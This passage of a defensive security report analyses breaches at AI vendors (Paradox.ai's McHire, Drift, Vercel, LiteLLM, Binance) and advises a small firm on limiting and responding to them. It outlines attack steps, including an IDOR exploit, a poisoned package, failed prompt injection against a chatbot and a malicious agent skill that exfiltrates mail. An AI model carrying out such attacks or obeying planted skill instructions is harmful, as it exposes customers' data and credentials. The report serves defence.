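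Other problems could instead make the gap look too small. A company that uses no AI can't have an AI breach and has no reason to control access to AI, so any such companies in the sample would make the group without AI breaches look more careless than it was. The study also leaves out companies that had no breach at all. If those companies have better controls than the 476, a comparison with them would show a wider gap.

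Companies that adopt AI quickly may also be the ones that skip controls. They would have more AI systems to attack, which would explain some of their extra breaches. IBM would need to compare companies with similar amounts of AI to separate the two effects, and it hasn't published such a comparison. Missing controls probably do raise the risk, but the eightfold figure doesn't measure by how much.

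The evidence is even weaker for breaches through vendors. About 34 organisations in the 2026 study reported compromised apps, APIs or plug-ins. Only about ten of the 126 had proper controls, so at least 24 of the 34 lacked them, and possibly all 34. But IBM asked organisations about their own controls, which an attacker who goes through a vendor may never encounter.

### Paradox.ai: the password was 123456

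McDonald's had an access control that attackers could simply walk around. About 90% of its franchisees screen job applicants through McHire, a site where a chatbot called Olivia collects contact details and available shifts. Paradox.ai, an AI vendor, built it. Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, two security researchers, describe how they got in during June 2025 in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*

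1. The login page for restaurant owners tried to send everyone through McDonald's own login system. It also had a small link for Paradox.ai's staff.
2. The researchers followed the link and entered 123456 as both username and password. This made them administrators of a test restaurant whose only employees worked for Paradox.ai. They still hadn't seen any real applicant's data.
3. They applied for a job at the test restaurant and watched how the site fetched their application. It asked for a record by number, and theirs was about 64,185,742.
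4. They asked for a lower number and received the contact details of a real applicant to McDonald's.

The site checked that the researchers had logged in but not whether they were allowed to see that record. Programmers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference. According to the researchers, anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have exploited it, so a dishonest restaurant owner could have read the same data, however strong the password on the owner's account. Multifactor authentication would probably have kept Carroll and Curry out, but it wouldn't have fixed the flaw.

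The usual summary, that a weak password exposed 64 million applicants, is therefore wrong about the cause and may be wrong about the number. The 64 million figure comes from how the records were numbered. Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) maintains that most of the records contained no personal information. The researchers downloaded seven records, and five contained personal information. Seven is too few to settle the matter, because if exactly half of all records held personal information, a random sample of seven would include five or more of them about 23% of the time.

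Paradox.ai found no sign that anyone else had used the account. The password stopped working within two hours of the researchers' first message.

The researchers' attempts at prompt injection failed against the chatbot, Olivia, apparently because it could give only prepared answers. The weaknesses were in the ordinary web software around it, and could have occurred at a company that doesn't sell AI, such as a payroll firm.

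McDonald's couldn't have changed the password, because the account belonged to its vendor. It wouldn't have learned of the problem from the vendor's paperwork either. In February 2019, Paradox.ai announced that it had passed two security audits, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II (Krebs on Security, 2025). The company told Krebs that it hadn't held its contractors to its own standards at the time. Nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019, and the yearly penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, had missed it. Carroll and Curry found the flaw in a few hours, so McDonald's could have found it by paying for its own test. A customer of Calder's size would struggle to get permission for a test, and even more to pay for one.

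Krebs also found that malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox.ai developer in June 2025. At one point the developer had used the same seven-digit password for accounts at several large customers, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox.ai replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked and that it had required multifactor authentication, one of the controls IBM names, since 2020. But the malware had also taken login cookies, which keep a browser logged in and can sometimes let a thief skip the second login check. One of the cookies was due to last until December.

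### Which control failed, and who could have fixed it?

In the Drift case, Salesloft's controls failed first. Salesloft hasn't explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account, so outsiders can't tell whether multifactor authentication would have stopped the intrusion. Customers' own multifactor authentication wouldn't have protected them against stolen tokens. Customers could have reduced the harm by keeping passwords out of their support cases, but they couldn't have prevented the theft from Salesloft.

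Vercel was better able to protect itself. On its own, it could have tightened the settings that apparently let an employee give Context.ai's app full access, and made customers' environment variables unreadable by default. Of the vendor breaches here, this one fits IBM's explanation best, although the control that mattered was a limit on outside apps rather than on Vercel's own AI.

Vercel's customers could have marked their keys as sensitive, and keys marked this way seem to have stayed safe, but customers had no say in which presentation tools Vercel's employees tried.

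Both attacks on LiteLLM depended on something having too much access. In March a security scanner could read the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, and in October an experimental agent platform held a token with the owner's full powers. LiteLLM could have fixed both problems, but its customers could not. No login rule of theirs would have stopped the poisoned package, because their own pipelines were supposed to download LiteLLM. Customers' access controls did affect how many keys they could lose, since a pipeline that installed the package may have exposed every key it could read.

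In the March attack, LiteLLM also hadn't pinned the scanner to a specific version. This wasn't an access-control failure, because the poisoned version would have run however few permissions it had.

### Binance: the AI tool belonged to the victim

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. During the attack, the attackers hijacked an AI tool, but it was Binance's own rather than a vendor's.

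In *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, Constantin (2026) recounts the attack from the company's incident report. It started in June, when an engineer who worked on the exchange's wallets used a search engine to find a developer tool and downloaded a tampered copy. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were.

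In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews with a fake company, the engineer downloaded a coding test containing malware. On October 20 the attackers used the engineer's computer, the second they had compromised, and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs withdrawals. They emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes, then moved on to others.

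The AI tool helped the attackers move from one engineer's machine to the next, but it didn't open the wallets, although some summaries of the case suggest it did. Binance reported in its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, that it had no evidence anyone had stolen a wallet's private key, the secret needed to approve payments from it. The attackers didn't need a key if they could get the signing service to approve the payments. The October attacker at LiteLLM had similarly used that company's own pipeline to sign a malicious release.

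In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said the AI tool was the only new element. Segal said the other methods were familiar, including reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. If that is right, weak access control explains much of the loss, and Binance could have tightened it without any vendor's help. Binance had to do some of this after the hack, when it rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026).

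Stricter access controls on the AI tool might have slowed the attackers on October 20. But they were working from a real employee's computer, so a check for employee status alone would have let them in.

### Keys and tokens have no second check

| Case | Main control that failed | Who could have fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Drift** | Protection of secrets and stored tokens | Salesloft |
| **Context.ai and Vercel** | Protection of stored tokens; limits on what staff could approve | Context.ai for the tokens; Vercel for the limits |
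| **LiteLLM, March** | Separation of publishing credentials from a scanner | LiteLLM |
| **LiteLLM, October** | Revocation of a leaked key; limits on an owner's token | LiteLLM |
| **Paradox.ai** | A check on who may see each record; a usable password | Paradox.ai |
| **Binance** | Limits on credentials and software deployment, by Segal's account | Binance |

Most of these attacks relied at some point on a non-human identity, such as an OAuth token or a key, which multifactor authentication doesn't protect. IBM's question about non-human identities is therefore more relevant to these attacks than its question about AI access controls. In 2026, 46% of organisations reported securing non-human identities in their AI workflows.

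Even within that 46%, some organisations had fairly weak protection. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by the law firm Baker Donelson, lists the methods they used. Among organisations that secured these identities, 55% reported managing them from creation to removal, 39% using a system for storing secrets and 36% monitoring their behaviour. These are about 25%, 18% and 17% of all organisations. Monitoring is the method most likely to catch a thief with a valid token, because the token looks genuine.

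IBM hasn't published how many of the organisations with AI breaches were in the 46%, so the comparison in the earlier table isn't possible here. The answers also cover only an organisation's own practices, not those of its vendors.

### What weak access control explains

If "access control" means any limit on who or what may do something, its failure played a part in every case in the table. A scanner could publish software, a forgotten test account gave access to real applicants' data, and a presentation tool had access to a hosting company's systems. In each of these, someone had granted more access than the job needed or had left it in place after it was no longer needed.

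IBM's 92% figure covers only the controls that an organisation places on its own AI. A lack of these controls explains little about how the attackers got into Salesloft, LiteLLM or Paradox.ai. If Calder added them, it would be no safer from a vendor's bad password, but it would lose less in some breaches, which is a good reason to add them.

Some failures happen without excessive access. A malicious complaints skill can steal messages using only the permissions its job requires. Notion had good reason to send chat transcripts to Fireworks for sorting, and the thieves took them from there. A backdoor in a model's weights works without anyone's login. A perfect score on IBM's question wouldn't have changed the outcome in these cases, where the customer mostly chooses whom to trust with the work and how much data to hand over.

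## Which controls reduce the risk before a vendor is breached?

Calder can limit how many vendors have access to its systems, how much each can reach and how long a stolen credential works. It can also keep many malicious releases off its computers, though it can't stop attackers from breaking into its vendors. Restricting the vendors with the most access usually brings the biggest reduction in risk. Removing unused vendors may help less, but it's so easy that Calder should do it first.

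### Fewer vendors with access

Calder can build an inventory of its AI tools from records it already has. Its mail system can list the outside apps that hold tokens, what each may do and who approved it. Expense claims show paid subscriptions, and network logs show free tools. Calder can then revoke access for any app that nobody has used in, say, three months.

Calder can also require an administrator to approve new apps. At Vercel, this would probably have blocked the "Allow All" permission that an employee gave Context.ai. But approval takes time, and an employee who has to wait a month for a presentation tool may sign up with a private account and paste company data into it, so a quick review may be safer than a thorough one.

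Installing fewer packages also reduces the risk. The poisoned Mistral package of May 2026 didn't harm LiteLLM, which sends requests directly to Mistral's service and doesn't install the package.

A vendor can supply a component list, or software bill of materials, for the packages that remain. CycloneDX, a standard format for these lists, now covers AI components, and Bhardwaj's SkillFortify can produce a list for agent skills. A list for Calder's assistant would give its packages and their versions, its model and, if the vendor knows them, its training datasets. On the morning of the March attack, someone could have searched that list for LiteLLM instead of asking developers who didn't know they had it.

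A component list doesn't block attacks, and checking one for known flaws is harder with AI software. Yang and colleagues note that standard databases lack many AI components and that AI projects often number their versions irregularly. For example, the model-running program llama.cpp uses build numbers such as b7824, which a tool built for numbers like 2.3.1 can misread. A software list also wouldn't include a model host such as Fireworks unless the vendor chose to add its suppliers.

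### Less within each vendor's reach

The permissions attached to an OAuth token are called scopes. If Calder's assistant only drafts replies to complaints, its integrator needs permission to read one shared mailbox, but not to send mail, open files or read the finance director's messages. Some apps, though, require broad access. Even a token limited to what the job requires would let a thief read every complaint in the mailbox.

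Calder should also use a separate API key for each application and provider, so that it can replace one without stopping the rest. Each key should have a spending limit. In the LLMjacking case that Read and McCarthy followed, the attacker made about 800,000 requests in thirty hours. A limit of $200 a day, promptly enforced, would have kept the bill to $600 at most, since thirty hours can include parts of three calendar days. However, the limit also stops Calder's own requests, so a thief can cause an outage by using up the allowance.

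Calder needs a limit at the provider as well as in the gateway. LiteLLM's gateway controls can tie an agent's access and spending to the person who started the request, which helps trace an expensive mistake. But a thief who copies the provider's key out of the gateway can send requests directly to the provider, where the gateway's limits don't apply.

Calder can keep a list of approved plugins and skills and let staff install only the copies it has reviewed. But a review covers only the code that exists at the time. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a harmless script fetched a package without specifying its version. When someone reviewed the script, the package could be harmless or not yet exist. The attacker later published a malicious version, and the script fetched it the next time it ran. Pinning the package to a specific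 version would have prevented this with almost no effort.

MCP servers can change after approval. Bhardwaj describes MCPShield, a tool that records a fingerprint of a server's configuration and detects later changes. The tool doesn't check whether the original configuration was safe.

A sandbox limits what an approved skill can do while it runs. Calder could let the complaints skill read one folder and connect only to the company's mail system. This would stop the skill from uploading messages to an attacker's server, even if the malicious instruction were in plain English, because the sandbox restricts actions and doesn't rely on spotting suspicious wording. The skill could still email the messages to the attacker if its job included sending email. Calder could require a person to approve each new recipient, but the assistant would then save less time.

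### Credentials that stop working sooner

Martin reported that, after the October attack on LiteLLM, attackers were using stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. A credential that lasted an hour rather than a day would usually have expired by then. But attackers can move faster, and the Klue thieves began copying data almost at once.

Malware that stays on a machine can also steal each new credential as it arrives. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the October malware requested the credentials for each infected cloud machine's own role. These credentials are temporary, but they typically last several hours, and the machine renews them automatically.

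Refresh tokens need separate treatment because they last much longer than access tokens. Some services replace the refresh token every time an app uses it and reject the old one. If a thief and the vendor both hold a copy, one of them will eventually present a token that has already been used, and the service can then cancel the whole connection. The thief may have hours or days of access before that happens.

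Another approach, which many services don't support, is to make a stolen token useless outside the vendor's systems. A service can bind the token to a secret key on the vendor's machine and require a fresh signature from that key with every request. Alternatively, it can accept the token only from the vendor's network addresses, which is simpler but breaks the connection if the vendor changes addresses without warning.

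Bound tokens wouldn't have prevented the Klue theft, because the malicious code ran inside Klue's service and could have sent its requests from there. But they would have limited the attacker to sending requests from that service, which Klue shut down the next morning.

### Keeping a bad release out

Pinning a version number doesn't help if an attacker points that version number to different code, as happened with the security scanner Trivy. Pinning by hash, the fingerprint of a file's contents, is safer because the installer rejects a file that doesn't match.

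LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* recommends pinning its container images by hash. It suggests ordinary version labels as a more convenient option, and LiteLLM promises not to overwrite them. That promise offers little protection if an attacker takes over the project.

Pinning only the packages that developers choose themselves isn't enough. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated a year of updates to projects that use npm, the main registry for JavaScript. In projects with at least 498 direct and indirect packages, pinning only the direct ones didn't reduce exposure to malicious updates and could increase it. About a quarter of the GitHub projects in the paper's data were that large.

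The researchers attribute this to npm installing several versions of one package side by side when requests conflict, since the extra copies may bring in more unpinned packages. Python's installer keeps one version of each package per environment, so pinning is less likely to backfire there, but unpinned indirect packages are still exposed.

A lock file solves much of this by recording the exact version of every package, direct and indirect, usually with its hash. But when a developer regenerates the file to get updates, the installer picks new versions, and one of them may be malicious.

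With a waiting period, the installer ignores any version younger than a set age, such as seven days, so that other people have time to find and remove malware. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's analysis of ten supply-chain attacks, eight of which had a window of less than a week. The sample is small and hand-picked, but both malicious LiteLLM releases also had windows of less than a week. The October package was on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes, so even a two-hour wait would have been just long enough to avoid it.

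Few projects used waiting periods at first. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. By the end of April 2026, 135 had adopted a waiting period, most often of seven days. Dependabot has since made a three-day wait the default, which will probably protect more projects than advice did. The study did not measure how many attacks the waiting periods stopped.

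Attackers could also exploit a gap in Dependabot's waiting period. For add-ons to GitHub's build system, such as Trivy's poisoned add-on, Dependabot measures age from the date of the underlying code change rather than the date of release. Code written 100 days ago and released yesterday would therefore pass a seven-day wait.

Waiting to install new releases delays fixes as well as malware. FutureSearch, whose engineer had first flagged the March attack, began staying a release or two behind on LiteLLM. It later installed a version that disrupted its billing, although a fix had been available for three weeks. A seven-day waiting rule would have allowed FutureSearch to install the fix, so a set waiting period is better than a loose habit of staying behind.

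Security fixes need an exception to the waiting period for updates. Datadog notes that each day's delay leaves accidental flaws open in packages a company already uses. Dependabot lets security updates skip the wait. LiteLLM argues that AI agents make delay more dangerous, because they can quickly turn a public fix into an attack on anyone who hasn't installed it. It now sends fixes for its most severe flaws to a private registry first. Organisations without access to that registry remain exposed until the public release.

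*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait to install a new release depend on somebody else to install it first and get hurt. The March attack supports this, since it came to light when a developer's computer froze. But in October the warning came from a researcher at a security company, and such companies inspect new releases whether or not customers install them. Waiting would work less well if everybody did it, but it would still help.

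### What a signature proves

A digital signature identifies who approved a file. A provenance record adds how the file was made. For software built on GitHub, the process usually goes like this:

1. The build system assembles the file and calculates its hash.
2. GitHub gives the build job a short-lived identity token that names the repository and the workflow, the set of instructions the job is following.
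3. Sigstore, a free signing service, checks that token and issues a certificate that soon expires. The job signs the file's hash, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log.
4. The system also produces a signed provenance record, which links the hash to the source repository, the workflow and the machine that ran it.
5. Before installation, the customer's computer recalculates the hash, checks the signatures, and compares the repository and workflow with the ones it expects.

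The poisoned TanStack packages of May 2026 would have passed all of these checks. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), published by SLSA, the project behind the main provenance standard, explains how. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automated job ran it with the project's privileges before anyone had accepted it. That code tampered with a package cache. When the release job later loaded the cache, the attacker's code copied the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish 84 malicious files. Their provenance records correctly named TanStack's repository and release workflow.

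Isolated builds would have made the TanStack attack much harder. At Level 2 of the SLSA standard, a hosted system builds the software and signs a record of the build. Level 3 also requires that one build can't tamper with another's cache or reach the signing credentials. Some reports credited TanStack with Level 3, but SLSA says its build system met only Level 2. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but its argument is sound because the attack depended on a shared cache. Isolation makes builds slower, since they can reuse less of each other's work. On GitHub, it also requires trusting whoever controls the shared build workflow.

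In the TanStack attack, both release jobs failed, yet packages appeared in the registry while the jobs were running. SLSA estimates that a simple alert for this combination would have detected the attack within minutes.

Signing offers limited protection when a malicious release comes from the vendor's own pipeline, as LiteLLM's did in October. After the March attack, LiteLLM had planned to add provenance so that users could verify that a release "came from us". After the October release, it had to replace its signing key and tell customers to trust the old key only for images published before that release.

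Since November 15, LiteLLM has signed its images with short-lived certificates instead of a stored key, as in the steps above. Customers now check that the signature came from a particular workflow in LiteLLM's release repository. But Jensen and Wang report that the October attacker altered that repository and ran a release through it, so the malicious version would probably have had a valid signature under the new system too.

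Customers also have to do some work to benefit. LiteLLM advises them to accept only signatures from the exact workflow, not any that match a loose pattern. Google's built-in signature check can't verify these signatures, and Amazon has no built-in check for this format, so customers of either may need to add their own verification step. A customer that accepts both the old key and the new certificates should remove the key once it no longer runs older releases, because an image that passes either check is accepted.

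A stronger check is for someone independent to rebuild the software from the public source code and compare the result with the released version. In October the two would have differed, because the malicious code came from a lookalike repository. This works only if the same source always produces the same file, which many projects can't yet guarantee.

Developers can sign models in much the same way. They hash each file in the model's folder and sign the list of hashes. A customer can then detect a replaced weights file or an extra adapter. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a vendor that adapts a model has to sign its own version and record which original it used. The signatures would let Calder trace the model back to its developer, though they wouldn't reveal a backdoor from poisoned training data. If the model runs on someone else's computers, Calder has to rely on the vendor to check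 the signatures.

### Fewer vendors or less access?

In the earlier example, Calder had 30 AI vendors, each with a 3% chance of a breach in a year. If it removes ten that nobody uses, the chance of at least one breach falls from about 60% to about 46% (1 − 0.97^20).

How much money this saves depends on what those ten vendors could reach. Suppose a breach would cost Calder $50,000 at each of the ten unused vendors, $100,000 at each of fifteen ordinary ones, and $1 million at each of five with broad access to mail and customer records. These figures are invented. The expected loss is the average Calder would lose per year over many years:

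expected yearly loss = 3% × (10 × $50,000 + 15 × $100,000 + 5 × $1,000,000) = $210,000

Suppose Calder then narrows the five broad vendors' access, so that a breach at one of them would cost $400,000 instead of $1 million.

| | Chance of at least one breach | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| **All 30 vendors** | 60% | $210,000 |
| **After removing ten unused vendors** | 46% | $195,000 |
| **After also narrowing access for five** | 46% | $105,000 |

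Narrowing access saves $90,000 a year, six times as much as removing the unused vendors, but doesn't change the chance of a breach. If a company reported only that chance to its board, removing the unused vendors would wrongly look like the more valuable project.

This result depends on the unused vendors having little access. If a breach at each one would cost more than $300,000, removing them would save more. That could easily be the case, because a vendor from a forgotten trial may still hold a token for the whole mail system. Calder therefore needs to check what each vendor can reach before deciding where to spend its time.

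The 46% figure depends on breaches being independent, but the expected losses are the same even if breaches are correlated, provided each vendor's chance of being breached stays at 3% and the total loss is the sum of the losses from each breach.

### Questionnaires and certificates

Many companies send vendors a security questionnaire before buying from them. Vendors fill it out themselves and usually describe their policies, so an honest answer can still be misleading. If a customer had asked LiteLLM in June whether it revoked exposed keys, the company could have sincerely said yes, because apparently nobody had noticed that one leaked key still worked.

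Certificates are better evidence because an outside auditor checks the vendor. But neither Paradox.ai's audits nor those LiteLLM arranged after the March attack prevented the failures at those companies.

Two cases are too few to show how much certificates help. Measuring that would require comparing breach rates at similar vendors with and without them, while accounting for the possibility that certified vendors may have more customers and attract more attacks. A certificate is reasonable evidence that a company has basic procedures, but weak evidence that it has disabled every forgotten access key.

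Calder would learn more from questions whose answers it can check. It could ask for a list of the tokens a vendor holds for it and when each was last used, then compare the list with its own mail system's records. It could also ask which companies run the vendor's models and whether it can restrict the vendor's tokens to certain network addresses. During a trial, it could revoke a token and see how long the vendor takes to reconnect. None of this needs an auditor, and a small customer can do most of it without the vendor's permission.

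### When in-house hosting only moves the risk

If Calder ran an open model on its own computers, no model provider would hold complaints from Calder's customers. But Calder would still download the model and the software to run it from outsiders, and it would have to do the security work that a provider would otherwise do.

Many organisations secure their AI gateways and model servers poorly. The security company Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways open to the internet and found that 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no login (Shriki, 2026, *Off Guard*). Hundreds also had a flaw that let an outsider start a session with an invented token. The share among all gateways is probably lower, because the scan covered only those that anyone could reach. Yang and colleagues describe the same problem with self-hosted model servers, which small teams often put online without a login.

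Hosting a gateway in-house protects customers even less than hosting a model in-house, because the gateway still sends every request to outside providers. The March attack exposed people who installed the malicious LiteLLM package on their own machines, but not customers of LiteLLM's hosted service.

In-house hosting reduces the risk for a company that can keep the server off the public internet, install security fixes promptly and have someone watch the logs. A bank with its own security team may manage that. Calder probably can't, and would do better to send less data to a provider that doesn't keep it.

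## What should a customer do once a vendor reports a breach?

A customer should cut off the vendor first and investigate afterwards. Calder loses a few hours of service if it disconnects its integrator over a false alarm, but if it waits for details while a thief has a working token, the thief can copy its mail in the meantime.

The warning may not come from the vendor. In March, CircleCI's *Reminder* told customers of its build-pipeline service to replace their credentials if they used LiteLLM, although CircleCI's own product was not involved in the attack.

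The work goes best in this order:

1. **Cut the connection.** Calder removes the vendor's access in its own mail system, or takes the machine with the poisoned software off the network. Until it does, the thief can keep copying.
2. **Preserve the logs.** Many services delete logs after a few weeks, and vendors often discover later that an attack began earlier than they thought. Calder should therefore save logs from well before the vendor's stated start date.
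3. **Revoke and replace credentials.** Calder has to isolate an infected machine before doing this, or the malware will steal the new keys too.
4. **Search for use of the stolen access.** The logs may show what the thief opened and whether the thief created any new accounts or keys.
5. **Find secrets inside the stolen data.** Every password or key in the stolen records may open another system, so Calder has to replace those as well.
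6. **Decide whether to reconnect.**

With two people, one can save logs while the other revokes credentials.

Google first advised Drift customers to search their logs and then replace their credentials. By then, Salesloft and Salesforce had revoked Drift's tokens, which closed its connection to Salesforce. When Google learned two days later that other connections were also exposed, Larsen and colleagues told customers to revoke and replace the credentials for those connections, then investigate.

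### Why deleting the package or changing the password isn't enough

The usual tool for checking or removing a Python package is a Python program, so running it would set off the malware in LiteLLM 1.107.0 again. Singh (2026) explains in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that the malware also started a background process, which could keep running after someone deleted its files. Cornelißen recommends looking for the malicious files by name, without starting Python, and preferably rebuilding the whole environment.

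Even a perfectly clean machine doesn't help with keys the attacker has already copied, because those work from anywhere until someone revokes them.

If the thief holds a refresh token, Calder has to remove the app's whole authorisation. Changing the password or cancelling the current access token is not enough.

A thief can also use stolen access to gain more access. Someone with a powerful cloud credential can add a new user, and someone who can read a mailbox can request a password reset for another service and open the link. Calder should look for users, keys and app permissions created since the breach began, and for reset emails that its staff didn't request.

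### Acting quickly without destroying evidence

The quickest way to deal with an infected machine is to delete it and build a new one, but that also deletes the evidence of what the attacker did. In its March *Security Update*, LiteLLM told users to remove the malicious file immediately and, two lines later, to preserve relevant evidence if their security team was investigating. Anyone who followed those steps in order would have deleted part of the evidence before reaching the instruction to preserve it.

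Calder can avoid most of this conflict by disconnecting the machine from the network but leaving it switched on. It can then copy the disk and, if someone knows how, the memory, before building a replacement. Restarting the machine would be a mistake. Cornelißen passes on LiteLLM's warning that restarting containers and emptying temporary folders can remove traces, so a customer that finds nothing can't assume it is safe.

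Revoking a stolen token hardly conflicts with preserving evidence, because it doesn't erase the mail provider's logs. Calder should take a screenshot of the app's permissions first, in case the list disappears with the app.

LiteLLM also chose speed over convenience in its response. Once it suspected that the attacker had taken over GitHub accounts, it removed every member of its GitHub organisation except one account it could trust, according to Jensen and Wang.

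A customer should replace keys without waiting for proof of theft. In October, customers might never have gotten that proof, because the malware encrypted the data before sending it. 박 (2026) points out in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* that even a complete recording of the network traffic wouldn't reveal what the malware took. A customer could only list what the machine could reach and assume that the attacker had all of it.

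Automated searches can also give false reassurance. LiteLLM's March notice included user-contributed scripts that searched build logs for the malicious versions. By default, they covered 08:00 to 12:44 UTC on the current day, although the notice told customers to check installations up to 16:00. Anyone who ran them the next morning without changing the dates would have searched the wrong day. If a job's log was no longer available, the scripts found no match for that job.

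### Six hours with a poisoned gateway

Suppose Calder runs its own copy of LiteLLM on a machine rented from Amazon. At 12:00 UTC on October 21, 2026, an automatic update installs version 1.107.0. Calder's IT manager hears about the attack at 18:00.

By then the malware has had six hours to copy credentials. It was also designed to repeat the theft every hour, so it has probably stolen any key that Calder added to the machine that afternoon. The attackers were testing stolen Amazon credentials by about 16:10, nearly two hours before the manager heard.

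At 18:05 the manager takes the machine off the network and asks a colleague to copy its disk. Working from a different computer, the manager lists what the malware could reach:

- the machine's Amazon role, the identity that lets it use Calder's other cloud services
- the model providers' keys in the gateway's database
- the database password, which also protects stored conversations
- a GitHub token that an engineer left on the machine
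- the gateway's own master key, and the keys it issues to staff

Nobody can use the gateway's own keys while the gateway is offline, so Calder only has to replace them before turning it back on.

For the other four, the manager needs to weigh how bad misuse would be, how soon it is likely and how long the replacement takes. If one person does all the work, a standard scheduling rule gives the best order:

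priority = (chance of misuse in the next hour × harm if misused) / time to replace

All the figures in this table are invented:

| Credential | Chance of misuse in the next hour | Harm if misused | Minutes to replace | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon role** | 10% | $20,000 | 10 | 1 |
| **GitHub token** | 2% | $30,000 | 5 | 2 |
| **Model providers' keys** | 30% | $3,000 | 20 | 3 |
| **Database password** | 3% | $40,000 | 60 | 4 |

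The database password could cause the most harm, but it comes last because changing it takes an hour and would delay the rest. The expected loss during the work is about $2,900 in this order, compared with about $5,800 if the manager started with the most harmful credential and worked down. It would be better still if a second person started on the database password straight away.

A company that can tolerate an outage in every service using these credentials can skip the ranking, cancel all the credentials within minutes, and issue new ones later.

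The Amazon role uses temporary credentials, with no password to change. The malware copies them every hour, so the thief's latest copy may be less than an hour old and still work. Amazon lets an administrator reject every session that began before a chosen time, and Calder should do that as soon as the machine is offline.

Calder can no longer stop the thief from copying the keys, and it may be too late to protect the stored conversations if the database accepted outside connections. But Calder may still avoid most of the bill for stolen AI use. In the LLMjacking case that Wiz's researchers followed, heavy use began only after four days, so replacing the key on the first evening would have prevented nearly all of it.

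Next, Calder searches its logs for connections to the lookalike of LiteLLM's web address where the malware sent its data. The attackers had registered that address on October 13. To check that the stolen credentials worked, the malware also sent Amazon a request to identify their owner, which should appear in Amazon's activity log around the time of installation. Use of the role from any computer other than Calder's own would be a stronger warning.

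Calder should repeat the search as researchers publish more signs of the attack. Microsoft's *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) included ways to detect the attack but came out two days after the release.

### Secrets inside the stolen records

Larsen and colleagues told Drift customers to search their own Salesforce records for the credentials the thieves were looking for. The suggested search terms included "password", "secret", "key", the opening letters of Amazon keys and the addresses of company login pages. They also recommended tools such as Trufflehog, which looks for text that resembles a credential.

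Customers could ask Salesforce for the exact queries the attackers had run. Those queries can narrow a company's search from all its records to the ones the attackers requested, which may save days of work.

If the thief came in through Calder's integrator, Calder has to search a mailbox instead. A search for "password" won't find an email that reads "log in as chef, same as last year", so someone who knows the mailbox should look through it too. Some of the secrets will belong to other companies. If the hotel chain once emailed Calder a login for its ordering site, only the hotel chain can replace that login, so Calder should warn the chain that day, even if the law allows more time.

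### What to ask before reconnecting

| Question for the vendor | Answer that supports reconnecting | Answer that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **How did the attacker get in?** | The stolen credential or software flaw, and the date the vendor dealt with it | "We have strengthened our security" |
| **When did the access begin and end?** | Dates, the evidence for them and how far back the logs go | The date the vendor noticed |
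| **Which of our data and credentials could the attacker reach?** | A full list, including items with no sign of theft | Only what the vendor knows the attacker took |
| **Which of your own credentials have you replaced?** | Everything within the attacker's reach, with a test that the old ones fail | "All affected credentials" |
| **How do you know your current software is clean?** | A comparison of the released files with the source code | A valid signature |
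| **Who else has checked, and what remains unfixed?** | A named outside firm, what it examined and a list of remaining work | A certificate from before the breach |

LiteLLM answered the question about software well after the March attack. For releases 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, it calculated each file's fingerprint, searched for signs of the malware and compared the contents with the source code on GitHub. Customers could then check their own copies against the published fingerprints.

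LiteLLM handled credentials better in October than in May, when it failed to revoke the leaked master key. Jensen and Wang wrote that LiteLLM had traced the tokens the attacker could have accessed but was revoking every token for every internal system and outside platform anyway. Revoking them all protects against mistakes in the tracing.

They also wrote on October 23, two days after the attack, that LiteLLM could safely publish a new release by the end of the day. They may have been right, but Calder would gain little by being among the first to install it, and could keep using an older, checked version while outsiders examined the new one.

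Calder should reconnect a vendor only if it still needs the product, the vendor has explained how the attacker got in and closed that route, and the old credentials fail when Calder tries them. The new connection should have narrower permissions than before, and somebody should check its activity every day for the first few weeks.

Some vendors never find out how the attacker got in, and others, like Salesloft so far, don't disclose it. If Calder depends on such a vendor, it could still reconnect, but only if it limits the vendor's access enough that it could tolerate a second theft.

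### When the vendor's first account is wrong

The Drift breach was first reported as limited to Salesforce. When that was corrected, customers who had connected Drift to their email or other systems had more tokens to revoke and more logs to search.

LiteLLM's correction in October, by contrast, didn't require customers who had already replaced their keys to do so again. On October 21, LiteLLM believed the attacker had found engineers' GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal server open to the internet. Two days later, it traced the attack to the master key it had leaked in May. The malicious version was the same in both explanations.

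The corrected account did matter for reconnecting, because it showed that the attacker had held an owner's access to LiteLLM's code since October 10, eleven days before the malicious release. In its first notice, LiteLLM had called all previous versions safe, so a customer could now reasonably ask how it had checked anything published during those eleven days. Singh separately found version 1.106.2 clean, which is some reassurance for customers who went back to it.

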